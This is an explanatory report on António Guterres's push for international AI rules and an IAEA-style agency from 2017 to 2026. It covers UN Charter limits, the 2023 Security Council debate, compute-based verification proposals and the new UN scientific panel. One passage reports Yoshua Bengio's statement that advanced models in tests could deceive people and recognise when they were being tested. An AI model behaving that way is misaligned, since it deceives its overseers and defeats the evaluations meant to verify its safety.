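# António Guterres's calls for binding AI rules and an international AI agency, 2017–2026

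## What a UN Secretary-General can do about AI, and what Guterres said before 2023

António Guterres, a former prime minister of Portugal, has been Secretary-General of the United Nations since January 2017, and his second term ends on 31 December 2026. He has asked the UN's 193 member states for an international AI body and, separately, for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated. In June 2023 he said the AI body could be inspired by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and in July 2023 he asked states to conclude the weapons treaty by 2026.

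The Secretary-General has no power to create binding AI rules or an international AI agency. The UN Charter, the organisation's founding treaty of 1945, gives him wide scope to make proposals but very little power to make decisions.

### The powers of the office

Under Article 97 of the United Nations Charter, the Secretary-General is the UN's "chief administrative officer". The General Assembly, where every member state has one vote, appoints him on the recommendation of the Security Council. He runs the Secretariat, the UN's permanent staff, and hires its people under rules that the Assembly makes. Article 98 obliges him to carry out other tasks that the Assembly and the UN's main councils entrust to him, and to report to the Assembly every year. The annual report comes with a speech to world leaders, which Guterres used to raise AI in 2017 and 2018.

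The Secretary-General's one explicit political power is in Article 99 of the UN Charter, which lets him bring to the Security Council any matter that "in his opinion" may threaten international peace and security. The Council then decides what, if anything, to do about it. Guterres invoked the article by name in December 2023, over the war in Gaza. Two days later, the United States vetoed the resulting ceasefire resolution.

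The UN Charter has no article on the two tools that matter more for AI, speaking in public and convening experts. They rest on long practice and on the independence that Article 100 protects by barring the Secretary-General and his staff from taking instructions from any government. He can therefore appoint a panel on a subject that governments have neglected and publish advice that some of them dislike, though nobody has to follow it.

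### Who can oblige a state

Diplomats use "legally binding instrument" to mean a treaty, or a protocol that states add to an existing one. It binds only the states that join it. This is a persistent weakness, because a government that dislikes the text can stay out.

The General Assembly controls the UN's budget and internal organisation, so it can create a new UN panel or a yearly conference. But when it addresses governments on a matter such as AI or weapons, its resolutions and declarations are recommendations under Articles 10 to 14 of the Charter. Governments are not legally bound to follow them, though they may carry political weight and start treaty negotiations.

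Only the Security Council can impose an obligation on every member state, under Article 25 of the UN Charter. A substantive decision needs nine of its fifteen votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States. This makes a binding AI rule hard to pass, since the United States and China are home to most of the companies that build the leading models, and either could block it alone. The Secretary-General has no vote in the Council or the General Assembly.

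### How the IAEA came into being

The General Assembly's first resolution, in January 1946, set up a commission to plan the international control of atomic energy. The United States and the Soviet Union deadlocked in the commission, and the Assembly dissolved it in 1952. Guterres cited the resolution in the United Nations' *Road map for digital cooperation* (2020) as the start of a long history in which the Assembly has steered technology towards good uses, but the deadlock makes it a less encouraging precedent than he suggested.

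A head of government, the American president Dwight Eisenhower, proposed the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to the General Assembly on 8 December 1953, in a speech known as "Atoms for Peace". Governments then negotiated its founding treaty, the Statute, which 81 nations approved unanimously in October 1956, according to the IAEA's *History*. The University of Vienna's *The IAEA's Early History* records that they adopted it at a separate conference at UN headquarters, that the text was almost as long as the UN Charter, and that it is still the agency's legal foundation. Approval did not bind any country to the Statute. The agency formally came into existence on 29 July 1957, a little over three and a half years after Eisenhower's speech, once 26 countries had ratified the Statute, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA celebrates 60th anniversary* (2017).

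The IAEA has its own treaty, so it is not a department of the UN. The IAEA (2016) describes itself as "an autonomous organization within the United Nations system". It has its own member states, budget and governing board, and the Secretary-General neither appoints its head nor directs its inspectors. An AI agency on the same pattern would also need a treaty that governments negotiate, sign and ratify. Unlike any Secretary-General, Eisenhower also spoke for a country that possessed the technology and could offer to share some of it.

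The IAEA's original task was narrower than its present reputation suggests. Under its Statute, it was to spread the benefits of atomic energy and ensure, "so far as it is able", that its own assistance did not serve any military purpose. Only three states had nuclear weapons when diplomats negotiated the text, and the University of Vienna's historians note that nonproliferation was not yet part of the policy vocabulary. Robert Strong's study of Eisenhower's arms control policy describes how, in practice, the IAEA became an inspection agency that oversaw nuclear arrangements between pairs of countries. If one government supplied another with a reactor, the agency could check what happened to it, but a country that built a plant entirely by itself had no obligations to the inspectors.

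A second treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, changed that. In force since March 1970, it obliges every member without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards on all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities. Most of what people mean by "an IAEA for AI" dates from then, more than sixteen years after Eisenhower's speech. The five nuclear powers that the treaty recognises still accept inspection only voluntarily, and India, Israel and Pakistan never joined.

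Safeguards are mostly bookkeeping. A state signs a safeguards agreement with the agency, declares its nuclear material and where it is held, and records every quantity that enters, leaves or changes form. Inspectors visit and compare those records with what they can count, weigh and sample. Between visits they rely on seals and cameras. The benchmark is the amount from which someone could make a bomb, which the agency puts at eight kilograms for plutonium.

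If the figures do not add up, or a state refuses access, the matter goes to the agency's Board of Governors, a group of 35 states. The Board can find a state in breach of its obligations and report it to the Security Council, as it did with Iran in 2006. The agency's own penalties stop at withdrawing assistance and suspending a state's membership rights. Anything harsher is up to the Council, where the veto applies again. Borchers, in *Zahlen, bitte! 350 inspectors for global nuclear safety*, judges the agency's record in curbing the spread of nuclear weapons to be mixed. (Whether a system built around weighing metal could be adapted to software is a dispute that began in earnest with Guterres's proposal of 2023.)

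### A forum for discussion, 2017 and 2018

Guterres has a background in engineering and took up AI early. In June 2017, five months into the job, he sent a video message to a summit in Geneva on the beneficial uses of AI. In *The Secretary-General's video message to the Artificial Intelligence for Global Good Summit* (Guterres, 2017), he named cybersecurity, human rights, privacy and the labour market as concerns, and warned that developing countries were most at risk of being left behind. He offered the UN as "a universal platform for discussion" but did not mention rules.

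Guterres went further on 19 September 2017 in *We are a World in Pieces* (Guterres, 2017), his first address to the opening of the General Assembly. He listed seven threats to the world and placed AI under the sixth, "the dark side of innovation", together with cyber war, the dark web and genetic engineering. He said that governments and international organisations were not prepared for such developments and that traditional forms of regulation did not apply. He called for "a new generation of strategic thinking, ethical reflection and regulation".

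Guterres used the word "regulation", but he was speaking of a whole family of technologies and did not specify what the rules should contain or who should write them. His only concrete offer was again the UN as a forum where governments, companies, academics and civil society could discuss the way forward. He did not propose an AI treaty or agency.

The speech's reputation has since grown. Guterres quoted it in July 2026 and recalled that only two other leaders had used the words "artificial intelligence" that year (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*). A UN News timeline from the same week, Johnson's *From AI to 'killer robots'*, lists the address as "an early call for AI controls". That description is generous, because the speech was an early warning that expressed only a general wish for regulation.

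The wording of the 2017 warning is less certain than later quotations suggest. In the English text, AI may have a dramatic impact on labour markets, "global security" and the fabric of societies. But Guterres delivered that passage in French, and the trilingual transcript, *Secretary-General's Address to the General Assembly* (Guterres, 2017), has "la société mondiale", or global society, where the English has "global security". Guterres may have misspoken, or the transcriber may have made an error. The reference to security that he quoted in 2026 may therefore come from the prepared English version rather than from what he said aloud.

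In 2018 Guterres began to use the office's other tool, the expert panel. He had named frontier technologies as a core priority in a speech that January, according to The Global Observatory, and in July he convened a High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation, with twenty members, led by Melinda Gates and Jack Ma. In September he issued the *UN Secretary-General's Strategy on New Technologies* (2018), a modest internal plan for UN staff and agencies. He wrote that work on new technologies was "not a new mandate", that many in industry and some governments did not see the UN as an obvious partner, and that governments and their societies were primarily responsible for managing the benefits and risks. On international norms, he promised to support dialogue and help carry out existing agreements.

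Guterres (2018) gave technology far more prominence in that month's *Address to the General Assembly*, which concentrated on two challenges, climate change and new technologies. Except in a passage on weapons that choose their own targets, he again proposed discussion as the remedy. He described the new panel as "a dialogue platform for all key actors" and urged states to use the UN as a platform too.

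### From advice towards regulation, 2019 to 2021

The panel's June 2019 report was more specific about AI than Guterres had been. The panel called for autonomous systems to be designed so that people could explain their decisions and humans would be accountable for their use. It also wanted audits and certification schemes to monitor whether AI systems met engineering and ethical standards, which was the closest any of these early proposals came to inspection.

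Guterres did not take up the panel's proposal in that form. In the road map he issued in response in June 2020, he described AI governance efforts as fragmented. There were already more than 160 sets of AI ethics and governance principles but no common platform for them, and developing countries were largely absent from the most prominent forums. He also said public authorities needed more expertise to oversee the technology.

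As a remedy, Guterres announced plans for an advisory body with members from governments, UN agencies, companies, universities and civil society. It would give guidance "to myself and the international community" on trustworthy and safe AI. It could also share good practice and serve as a place to "exchange views" on standards and compliance, but it would not audit anyone. A Secretary-General can set up such a body on his own authority because it cannot bind others. Even so, he did not convene an advisory body on AI until October 2023.

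In the road map, Guterres treated regulation as a matter for governments. He called on member states to put human rights at the centre of their laws and regulatory frameworks for digital technologies. He did not ask for international rules on AI in general. The only global prohibition in the text is the ban on autonomous weapons that he had already called for.

His next major statement, the United Nations report *Our Common Agenda* (2021), was the kind of task that Article 98 provides for, because member states had asked him for recommendations in their declaration on the UN's seventy-fifth anniversary. The report covers subjects from vaccines to outer space, and only one sentence makes a proposal about AI in general. Guterres suggested that governments, companies, civil society and the UN agree on a Global Digital Compact, a statement of shared principles for the digital world, and said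 it "could also promote regulation of artificial intelligence" in line with shared global values.

This was a shift, because Guterres had now tied the regulation of AI to a particular international document, the proposed Global Digital Compact. But the compact did not yet exist, he described it as a set of principles rather than a treaty, and it would at most encourage regulation that states would have to enact. He wrote in *Our Common Agenda* that states play the primary role in making international law and that it was ultimately for them to decide which fields needed better governance.

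Elsewhere in the same report, he made much bolder proposals. He wanted the World Health Organization to have an independent capacity for verification during pandemics. For outer space, he wanted a mix of binding and non-binding norms and a global regime to coordinate traffic, and for autonomous weapons he wanted internationally agreed limits. In 2021 he did not yet ask for binding rules or a body to check facts on the ground for AI as a whole, probably because he still saw it as one of several digital problems.

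AI became a higher priority for Guterres after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In May 2023 he published a fuller outline of the compact, the United Nations' *A Global Digital Compact* (2023), which included AI governance among three areas where he considered cooperation urgent.

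## The 2023 proposal for an AI agency and the first Security Council debate

Guterres expressed support for an international AI agency on 12 June 2023, in answer to a reporter's question. The press conference was about a policy brief on lies and hate speech online, and his opening statement did not mention an agency. He said that the world must take seriously the experts who compared AI's dangers to nuclear war, but that generative AI, which produces text and images, must not distract governments from the damage that digital technology was already doing.

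Edith Lederer of the Associated Press asked whether the UN should start discussing AI when world leaders gathered that September. According to the UN's transcript, *Secretary-General Urges Broad Engagement from All Stakeholders*, Guterres replied that he would not compete with a summit that one country was already planning, and that he would appoint expert advisers. He then said he "would be favourable to the idea" of an AI agency "inspired by" the IAEA.

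Asked in a follow-up question how he pictured the agency, Guterres answered that "only Member States can create it, not the Secretariat of the United Nations". He liked the IAEA because it was a solid institution built on knowledge and, "even if limited, it has some regulatory functions". He did not suggest a mandate, a budget or a date.

Some of his other answers that day fit poorly with the idea of an inspectorate. He called it "practically impossible" to settle the rules once and for all in such a fast-moving field, and thought that norms written today would probably be out of date tomorrow. For most of AI he preferred codes of conduct and other "soft law", which is not legally binding and could be continually revised by governments, companies and scientists. He also wanted governments to draw some red lines, and gave a ban on autonomous weapons as an example of what only international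 law could do.

Reuters' *UN chief backs idea of global AI watchdog like nuclear agency* (2023) describes Guterres as backing a proposal by AI executives. This fairly describes the idea's origin, since OpenAI had published such a proposal three weeks earlier and its chief executive had recently attended a meeting of the UN's senior managers. But Guterres did not endorse OpenAI's plan. He said only that people had discussed an agency "on different platforms", and remarked that it was unclear what some developers meant when they asked for regulation.

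### OpenAI's version

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), a short post of 22 May by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, is much more specific. They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would exceed expert skill in most fields, and that the world would eventually need "something like an IAEA" for the most powerful systems. The agency would oversee any project above a threshold of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and limit how widely they deployed a system. Tracking computing power and energy use would help make this workable. Companies could first adopt parts of the scheme voluntarily, and individual countries could then put it into law.

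OpenAI wanted no licences or audits of this kind for systems below the threshold. Altman and his colleagues judged that the systems of the day posed risks comparable to those of other internet technologies. They also wanted the agency to focus on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival, and to let each country decide what an AI may say. OpenAI was using the same comparison as Guterres for a rather different body, one that would have had no authority over ChatGPT as it then stood or over the disinformation he had called the press conference to discuss.

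### The speech of 18 July 2023

Five weeks later Guterres took the idea to the Security Council. The United Kingdom, which held the presidency that month, had convened what United Nations' *Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the debate, calls the Council's first formal meeting on the subject. (China had hosted an informal one on emerging technologies in 2021.)

Most of the risks Guterres named involved deliberate misuse. He warned that terrorists, criminals and governments could use AI to cause death and destruction "on an unimaginable scale", and that the technical and financial barriers were low. He said attackers were already using AI against critical infrastructure and the UN's own peacekeeping and aid operations, and that generative AI could be a turning point for disinformation and hate speech. He also worried about malfunctioning systems and about AI combined with nuclear weapons,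 biotechnology, neurotechnology and robotics. He repeated the warnings of AI's creators about existential risk but did not estimate it himself.

Guterres (2023), in *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, then welcomed calls from unnamed member states for "a new United Nations entity". The entity would help countries benefit from AI and reduce its risks, and would "establish and administer internationally-agreed mechanisms of monitoring and governance". It would also lend expertise to governments that had too little, and could support research on AI for development. Monitoring was the most ambitious of these tasks, but "internationally-agreed" meant that states would decide what to monitor. In the same speech, he separately repeated his request for a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026.

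Guterres named the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as models for the entity. His own text joins the last two with "or", while the Council's verbatim record has "and". "Or" makes better sense because the three organisations do very different work.

An AI agency modeled on the IAEA would keep records of something countable, inspect the sites where companies build AI, and report violations.

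ICAO writes common safety standards for civil aviation, and national authorities put them into law and enforce them on airlines. An AI counterpart could set rules for testing powerful systems and check whether each country's regulator applied them. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, distinguishes a body like ICAO, which certifies jurisdictions, from one like the IAEA, which monitors firms and facilities and may inspect them itself. He adds that the difference is more of a spectrum than a sharp division.

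Scientists review published climate research for the IPCC, and governments approve the summaries. The IPCC does not carry out inspections or set standards. A similar panel for AI could tell governments what researchers know about the technology's capabilities and dangers. Governments could set it up without a treaty because it would not oblige them to do anything.

Guterres did not choose among the three. This probably made the idea easier to support, since a government could welcome an "entity" with only a scientific panel in mind. But it left open whether the new body would have any power over companies or states. At the General Assembly that September, he urged leaders to quickly consider a body like the IAEA, according to The Washington Times (2023).

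### The debate in the Council

Two outside experts spoke after Guterres, and neither asked for an agency. The first was Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, according to the verbatim record of the UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023). He argued that governments could not leave AI development solely to companies, which had the computers, data and money and would otherwise keep shaping it alone. He compared the state of the field to building engines without understanding combustion.

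Clark's main recommendation was to develop tests for AI systems. He said there were no standards or even best practices for checking the most advanced systems for misuse, discrimination or safety, which made it hard for governments to hold developers to account. He predicted that "grand policy ideas that are not supported by effective measurements and evaluations" would fail. He did not direct this at Guterres, but the lack of tests was a serious problem for anyone who wanted AI inspectors, because in 2023 nobody had a figure for AI comparable to the amount of plutonium needed to make a bomb.

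Yi Zeng, of the Institute of Automation at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, said that existing systems process information without understanding it, so people should never let them make life-and-death decisions. He nevertheless thought that both near-term and long-term AI carried a risk of human extinction. He wanted the UN to play a central role in a framework for AI and suggested that the Council set up a working group on AI for peace and security. No Council member took up that suggestion in its statement.

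The British foreign secretary, James Cleverly, said that AI should be open, responsible, secure and resilient. He praised the work of existing organisations and promoted Britain's planned autumn summit on AI safety. He did not mention a new agency, although, according to Reuters, his prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had supported the idea.

The United States did not mention one either. Its representative described a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, a meeting between President Biden and leading AI companies, and an American draft declaration on the responsible military use of AI, which he encouraged every country to endorse. He welcomed further discussion in the Council, including about when to act against governments or other groups that misused AI.

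China was more supportive of the UN. Its representative backed a "central coordinating role" for the organisation, said that many of Guterres's proposals deserved study, and wanted humans to be able to "press the pause button at critical moments". He also cited a Chinese policy paper in favour of an international mechanism open to all countries. But he insisted that each country should be able to govern AI according to its own conditions, which would be hard to reconcile with foreign inspections. He accused "exclusive clubs" of developed countries of obstructing other countries' technological progress.

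Russia's representative said, "We are opposed to establishing supranational oversight bodies for AI." He doubted that the Security Council was the right place for the discussion, saw no established link between AI as such and international peace, and expected experts to need years to work out the risks. Russia could stay out of any AI treaty that other countries negotiated, and it could veto Council action on an inspector's report.

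Two elected members, Brazil and Ghana, also doubted that the Council was the right forum, but for a different reason. Both wanted international rules or principles for AI, but they did not want fifteen countries to write them for everyone else. Brazil's representative warned against treating a mostly civilian technology as a security problem and said that the General Assembly was better suited to a long-term discussion. Ghana's representative agreed that developing principles for AI should not be "the preserve of the Security Council".

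Elected members also came closest to calling for binding rules. Ecuador's representative said ethical principles were not enough and asked for a legally binding international framework. Mozambique's deputy foreign minister favoured a treaty to govern and monitor AI, but only if credible evidence of an existential risk emerged.

The meeting lasted a little over two hours, and the Council did not vote or adopt any text. Guterres had credited "some Member States" with the call for a new UN entity, but none of the fifteen Council members asked for an agency like the IAEA during the debate.

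### Whether the IAEA comparison holds

Guterres had himself raised two of the main objections in his July speech. He said that AI tools, unlike nuclear material, can move around the world "leaving very little trace", and that private companies lead the field to a degree with few parallels in other strategic technologies. Belfield notes that those who proposed an "IAEA for AI" in 2023, including Guterres, had no substantive plan, and that critics responded accordingly. Researchers have since supplied much of the missing detail.

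Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that most analyses of the IAEA model stressed its limitations. Cha, Chesterman, and Law and Ho all emphasise how hard it is to monitor software that spreads and changes quickly. Hausenloy and Dennis add that AI develops faster than institutions can respond. Bodini and Chesterman point out that governments share no view of AI's dangers comparable to the one that followed the bombing of Hiroshima.

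The IAEA's inspection methods are hard to apply to software. A theft of nuclear material shows up as a shortfall in the agency's accounts. A trained AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, and someone can steal it by copying the file, which leaves nothing missing. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) makes the same objection about what a model can do. It argues that AI capabilities have no equivalent of the material the IAEA verifies, and that without a solution to this problem, a proposal would copy the institution's form "without its epistemic foundation".

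Supporters of an agency usually reply that it could inspect the hardware. Developers train the largest models on huge numbers of specialised chips, in data centres that use a great deal of electricity. Belfield estimates that a regulator of such training could concentrate on five to ten very large companies. He also finds that the supply chain is more concentrated than the nuclear one. Many steps in the production of AI chips depend on one to three companies, whereas each of the civilian goods that nuclear exporters control for their possible military use has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide. If computing power kept growing at the same rate, the largest training run of 2030 could need five gigawatts, as much as the largest nuclear power plants supply, and a site of that size would be hard to hide.

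Baker's 2023 study of nuclear arms control, which Hatz presents as a counterpoint to the sceptics, reaches a similar conclusion. Baker thinks verification for AI could become about as manageable as it has been for nuclear weapons, provided governments focus on chips and develop the methods in advance.

Some of those methods are ordinary. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes joint monitoring of a data centre's entrances, fences and cameras, so that nobody can secretly add or remove chips, and rates it as highly feasible in less than two years. This would keep the chip count accurate but would not show what the chips were used for.

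*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, suggests monitoring power use, heat and network traffic, and compares this to the round-the-clock surveillance that the IAEA already uses. Its inspectors could also limit the speed of the connections between chips. Large training runs need chips to exchange data constantly, so slow connections would hinder training while still allowing people to use finished models. Belfield describes a further check, in which an auditor sends coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that does not reply in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns nothing about the content of the work, which protects companies' secrets.

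Hardware checks still leave a large gap. According to Hatz, even Sastry and colleagues, who favour governing AI through chips, accept that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive, and that the release of a model's weights has no nuclear equivalent. Inspectors at a data centre could stop a forbidden training run, but they could do little about a model already in circulation. Belfield also acknowledges that his case would be much weaker if better algorithms reduced the need for computing power, or if developers learned to spread training across many sites. Governments use computing power as a stand-in for danger because they often learn what a system can do only after a company has trained it, so the shortage of good tests that Clark described would also hamper inspectors.

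The objection about private companies is less serious, because treaties bind states and states can regulate the firms on their territory. Nuclear governance already works this way. The IAEA verifies and reports, and national authorities regulate the plants. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* rates that division of authority the clearest among its cases. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* adds that governments have often monitored private commercial facilities continuously. Companies would have good reason to fear leaks, and Belfield wants pilot projects to find ways to inspect without giving information away.

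The IAEA verifies commitments that states made in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, as *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) points out. No comparable treaty on AI existed in 2023, so an AI agency's inspectors would have had no commitments to verify.

Defenders of the comparison answer that the IAEA also existed before the treaty, which only later strengthened its role, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes. Belfield adds that the IAEA's first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors. An AI agency could likewise start with shared standards and voluntary checks, and take on inspections as governments came to trust it.

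But from the start, the IAEA could offer countries civilian nuclear technology in exchange for accepting safeguards. Belfield would offer access to advanced chips instead. Under his proposed "Secure Chips Agreement", only countries that complied with the AI agency's safeguards could import the best chips. This would matter less to a country that could make its own. China, which complained in the Council about technological barriers, might well see the agreement as another exclusive club.

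Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz summarises, argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other and both saw an advantage in keeping the weapons from spreading. They think a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share an understanding of what stability would mean and why restraint would benefit them. If an AI agency were founded before a treaty, as the nuclear one was, the treaty might therefore take a long time to follow.

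## What states created instead of an agency, 2023 to 2026

Between 2023 and 2026, UN member states set up a scientific panel on AI and a yearly conference on governing it. They did not create an agency, and neither the panel nor the conference can inspect a company or oblige a government to do anything. These decisions largely followed the advice of experts whom Guterres had chosen.

### The Advisory Body's report

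Guterres convened the High-level Advisory Body on AI in October 2023, four months after he first spoke in favour of an agency. Its 39 members came from governments, companies, universities and civil society. Carme Artigas, then Spain's state secretary for digitalisation and AI, and James Manyika, a senior executive at Google, led it. In *Artificial Intelligence Advisory Board's Report 'a Crucial Milestone'*, Guterres recalled asking the body how to share AI's benefits while dealing with its challenges, at a time when a small group of countries and companies held most of the power over the technology.

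The experts published their final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024. They complained mainly that most of the world had no part in writing AI rules. They compared seven international non-UN initiatives, including the declaration from Britain's 2023 safety summit. Seven countries had joined all of them, while 118 countries, mostly developing ones, had joined none.

They made seven recommendations. The first two were an international scientific panel and a twice-yearly policy dialogue. The others were an exchange for technical standards, a network of training centres, a global fund to help poorer countries get computing power and skills, a framework for sharing data, and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat. None of these would have had authority over companies or governments.

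The Advisory Body considered an international AI agency but did not recommend one at that stage. It wrote that states might need a stronger institution that could monitor, verify and enforce if AI's risks became more serious and more concentrated. Its possible thresholds included the prospect of AI systems that nobody could control or contain, and the use of systems that nobody could trace back to a person, company or state. Signs of "superintelligence" might also count, though the experts saw none in the systems of 2024.

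They recognised that waiting was dangerous, because AI is so fast and opaque that a response might come too late if it began only after a threat appeared. They relied on the scientific panel and the dialogue for early warning, and left member states to decide whether to start formal negotiations.

The agency was therefore postponed rather than rejected, but the conditions for reviving it were vague. There was no agreed test of whether an AI system is controllable, much the same gap Jack Clark had described to the Security Council a year earlier. A government that disliked the idea could always reply that the conditions had not yet been met.

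### A compact, a panel and a yearly meeting

On 22 September 2024, days after the report came out, the General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact as an annex to a broader declaration, the Pact for the Future. Guterres had suggested the compact in 2021 as a way to promote AI regulation. In the final text, which is not legally binding, states committed to creating a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI. They did not create the fund, but asked Guterres to propose voluntary ways of paying for AI training and equipment in developing countries.

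States then took eleven months to agree on how the two bodies would work. The Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote on 26 August 2025. Guterres called it a "pathbreaking milestone" in the United Nations' *Secretary-General Welcomes General Assembly Decision to Establish New Mechanisms Promoting International Cooperation*.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. Guterres proposed the members and the Assembly appointed them. No more than two may have the same nationality. They review existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects, except in the military field, and publish a yearly report that must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". They can tell governments that a type of system is dangerous, but recommending a ban is outside their role. They also have no right to demand information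 from AI companies. The Panel resembles the climate panel more than it resembles the other two models Guterres named in 2023.

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is open to all 193 member states, along with companies, researchers and civil society. It meets for two days a year to discuss civilian AI and receive the Panel's report. Its co-chairs then write a non-binding summary. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, nevertheless called the Panel and the Dialogue "building blocks of a new architecture of technology governance", according to Kashmir Life's *UN Chief Urges Human Control Over AI as Global Governance Push Advances*.

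The agreement among states did not last. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the Panel's members by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. Russia, which had opposed any supranational oversight of AI in 2023, voted in favour, as did China and most of America's allies. The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, called the Panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and competence and said AI governance was not for the UN to dictate. She also said the United States would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence.

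According to Johnson, the Panel warned in June 2026 that AI could do catastrophic damage, whether by itself or in the hands of people with bad intentions, and was developing faster than scientists could understand it or governments could adapt. The Panel's co-chairs presented its first report at the opening of the Dialogue in Geneva on 6 July. One of them, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, said there was no sign of a slowdown. He added that in "highly concerning" tests, the most advanced models had shown that they could deceive people and recognise when they were being tested.

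This matters for the Advisory Body's thresholds, since a model that behaves well only because it has recognised a test is difficult to certify as controllable. But the Panel's mandate does not allow it to recommend that states now negotiate an agency, and no other UN body is responsible for deciding when a threshold has been crossed.

In November 2026 the Panel also published a brief on how countries can build their own AI expertise. According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), the Panel recommended that countries test AI systems in their own languages, because models perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many African languages and Caribbean creoles.

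The Dialogue's clearest achievement so far is attendance. Guterres said that 111 of the countries in Geneva had never before taken part in any discussion on AI. This partly answers the Advisory Body's complaint about exclusion, although attending a two-day meeting matters much less than having a say over how companies build AI. The next Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027.

### What Guterres asked for in 2026

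With both bodies in place, Guterres asked for more in his last year in office. In Geneva on 6 July, he called for "common baselines for frontier systems", meaning minimum requirements for the most advanced AI, and for common methods of evaluating and verifying risks. He argued that incompatible national rules would raise costs and protect nobody. He wanted people to make the important decisions in justice, healthcare and policing, and to answer for them.

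He also proposed an AI Child Safety Pledge with three rules for any system a child can reach. Companies should not release such a system without child-specific safety tests and independent oversight. They should not allow their AI to generate sexual images of children, and should detect, report and remove any that appear. If a child shows signs of distress, the system should stop and connect the child with a human who can help. Signing the pledge is voluntary, but its rules were more precise than anything he asked of governments that day.

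In September, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX called for a slowdown in AI development, while those of Nvidia and Meta wanted to press on, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). At a press conference on 16 September, Guterres listed "runaway" AI as one of three existential threats, alongside the climate crisis and inequality. He said voluntary pauses would not work if only a few countries took part, and warned against "a race to the bottom on AI safety", according to Global Issues' *AI, climate and conflicts top Guterres's agenda ahead of General Assembly* (2026).

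Six days later, in his final address to the General Assembly, he asked the countries leading in AI to share information about new safety risks and cooperate on testing. *UN chief calls for AI curbs and end to wars* (Slodkowski, 2026) reported that he also urged leaders to work towards a multilateral AI risk management framework with credible oversight and to create the conditions for "the responsible pacing of AI", though he did not specify a pace.

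Guterres set a deadline for the framework on 23 November in Bridgetown, at an AI safety summit he hosted with the prime minister of Barbados, Mia Mottley. He asked member states "to develop within the next year" a framework for AI risk management, "backed by independent and credible oversight", according to The Express Tribune. But as the summit closed, he told reporters that states should "begin discussions" on such a framework, allAfrica reported. The two requests are compatible, but a government could meet the second by holding a meeting, without developing a framework.

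The framework Guterres proposed would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, standards, basic transparency requirements and independent evaluation of advanced models. Countries would also receive help putting these into practice. He wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses so that countries could learn from each other, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

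Gill described the framework as something countries could use to build their own national systems for AI safety, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation," he told reporters three days before the summit. Many countries have little to build on. Gill noted that high-income countries have 500 teams for responding to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six.

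The summit issued a call for governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI expertise in developing countries. Participants also proposed regional pools of computer chips that countries could share. The summit did not produce a negotiated agreement, and its organisers had not planned one. Mottley went further than these proposals, agreeing that a government like hers should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a foreign company's models in an emergency, and said this should be a condition of sale.

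On 24 November, in New York, Guterres repeated to the Security Council his requests for common baselines, testing methods and a framework. He added that accountability must extend to the companies that build AI, because "power on this scale cannot go unaccountable". According to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), he compared AI with aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, which people trust because governments hold the makers to account.

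That was as close as he came to the agency he had favoured in 2023. He did not ask for one in his Geneva speech, and news reports of his later appearances mention no such request. He now asked for many things an agency might do, such as testing, verification and oversight, but proposed no institution to do them. This was probably a concession to what states would accept. But independent oversight is hard to imagine unless the law requires companies to admit inspectors or the companies agree to admit them. If the framework is voluntary, each country would have to pass such a law itself, and most of the companies concerned are in two countries.

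### The American objection

President Donald Trump dismissed global control of AI as a "globalist scheme" on 22 September 2026, the day of Guterres's final address. His administration had held this position since at least September 2025, when Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief technology adviser, told the Security Council that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. The administration prefers to deal with companies directly. In September 2026, Trump also hosted American technology executives who agreed to a voluntary code of conduct on AI safety.

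Serious arguments support this view. International rules take years to negotiate and are difficult to change afterwards, while AI changes within months. Guterres had made a similar point in 2023. A government can amend its own AI law if it makes a mistake, but nearly 200 governments would find it much harder to amend a shared rule. Until they did, the mistake would apply everywhere, and no country could show that a different approach worked better.

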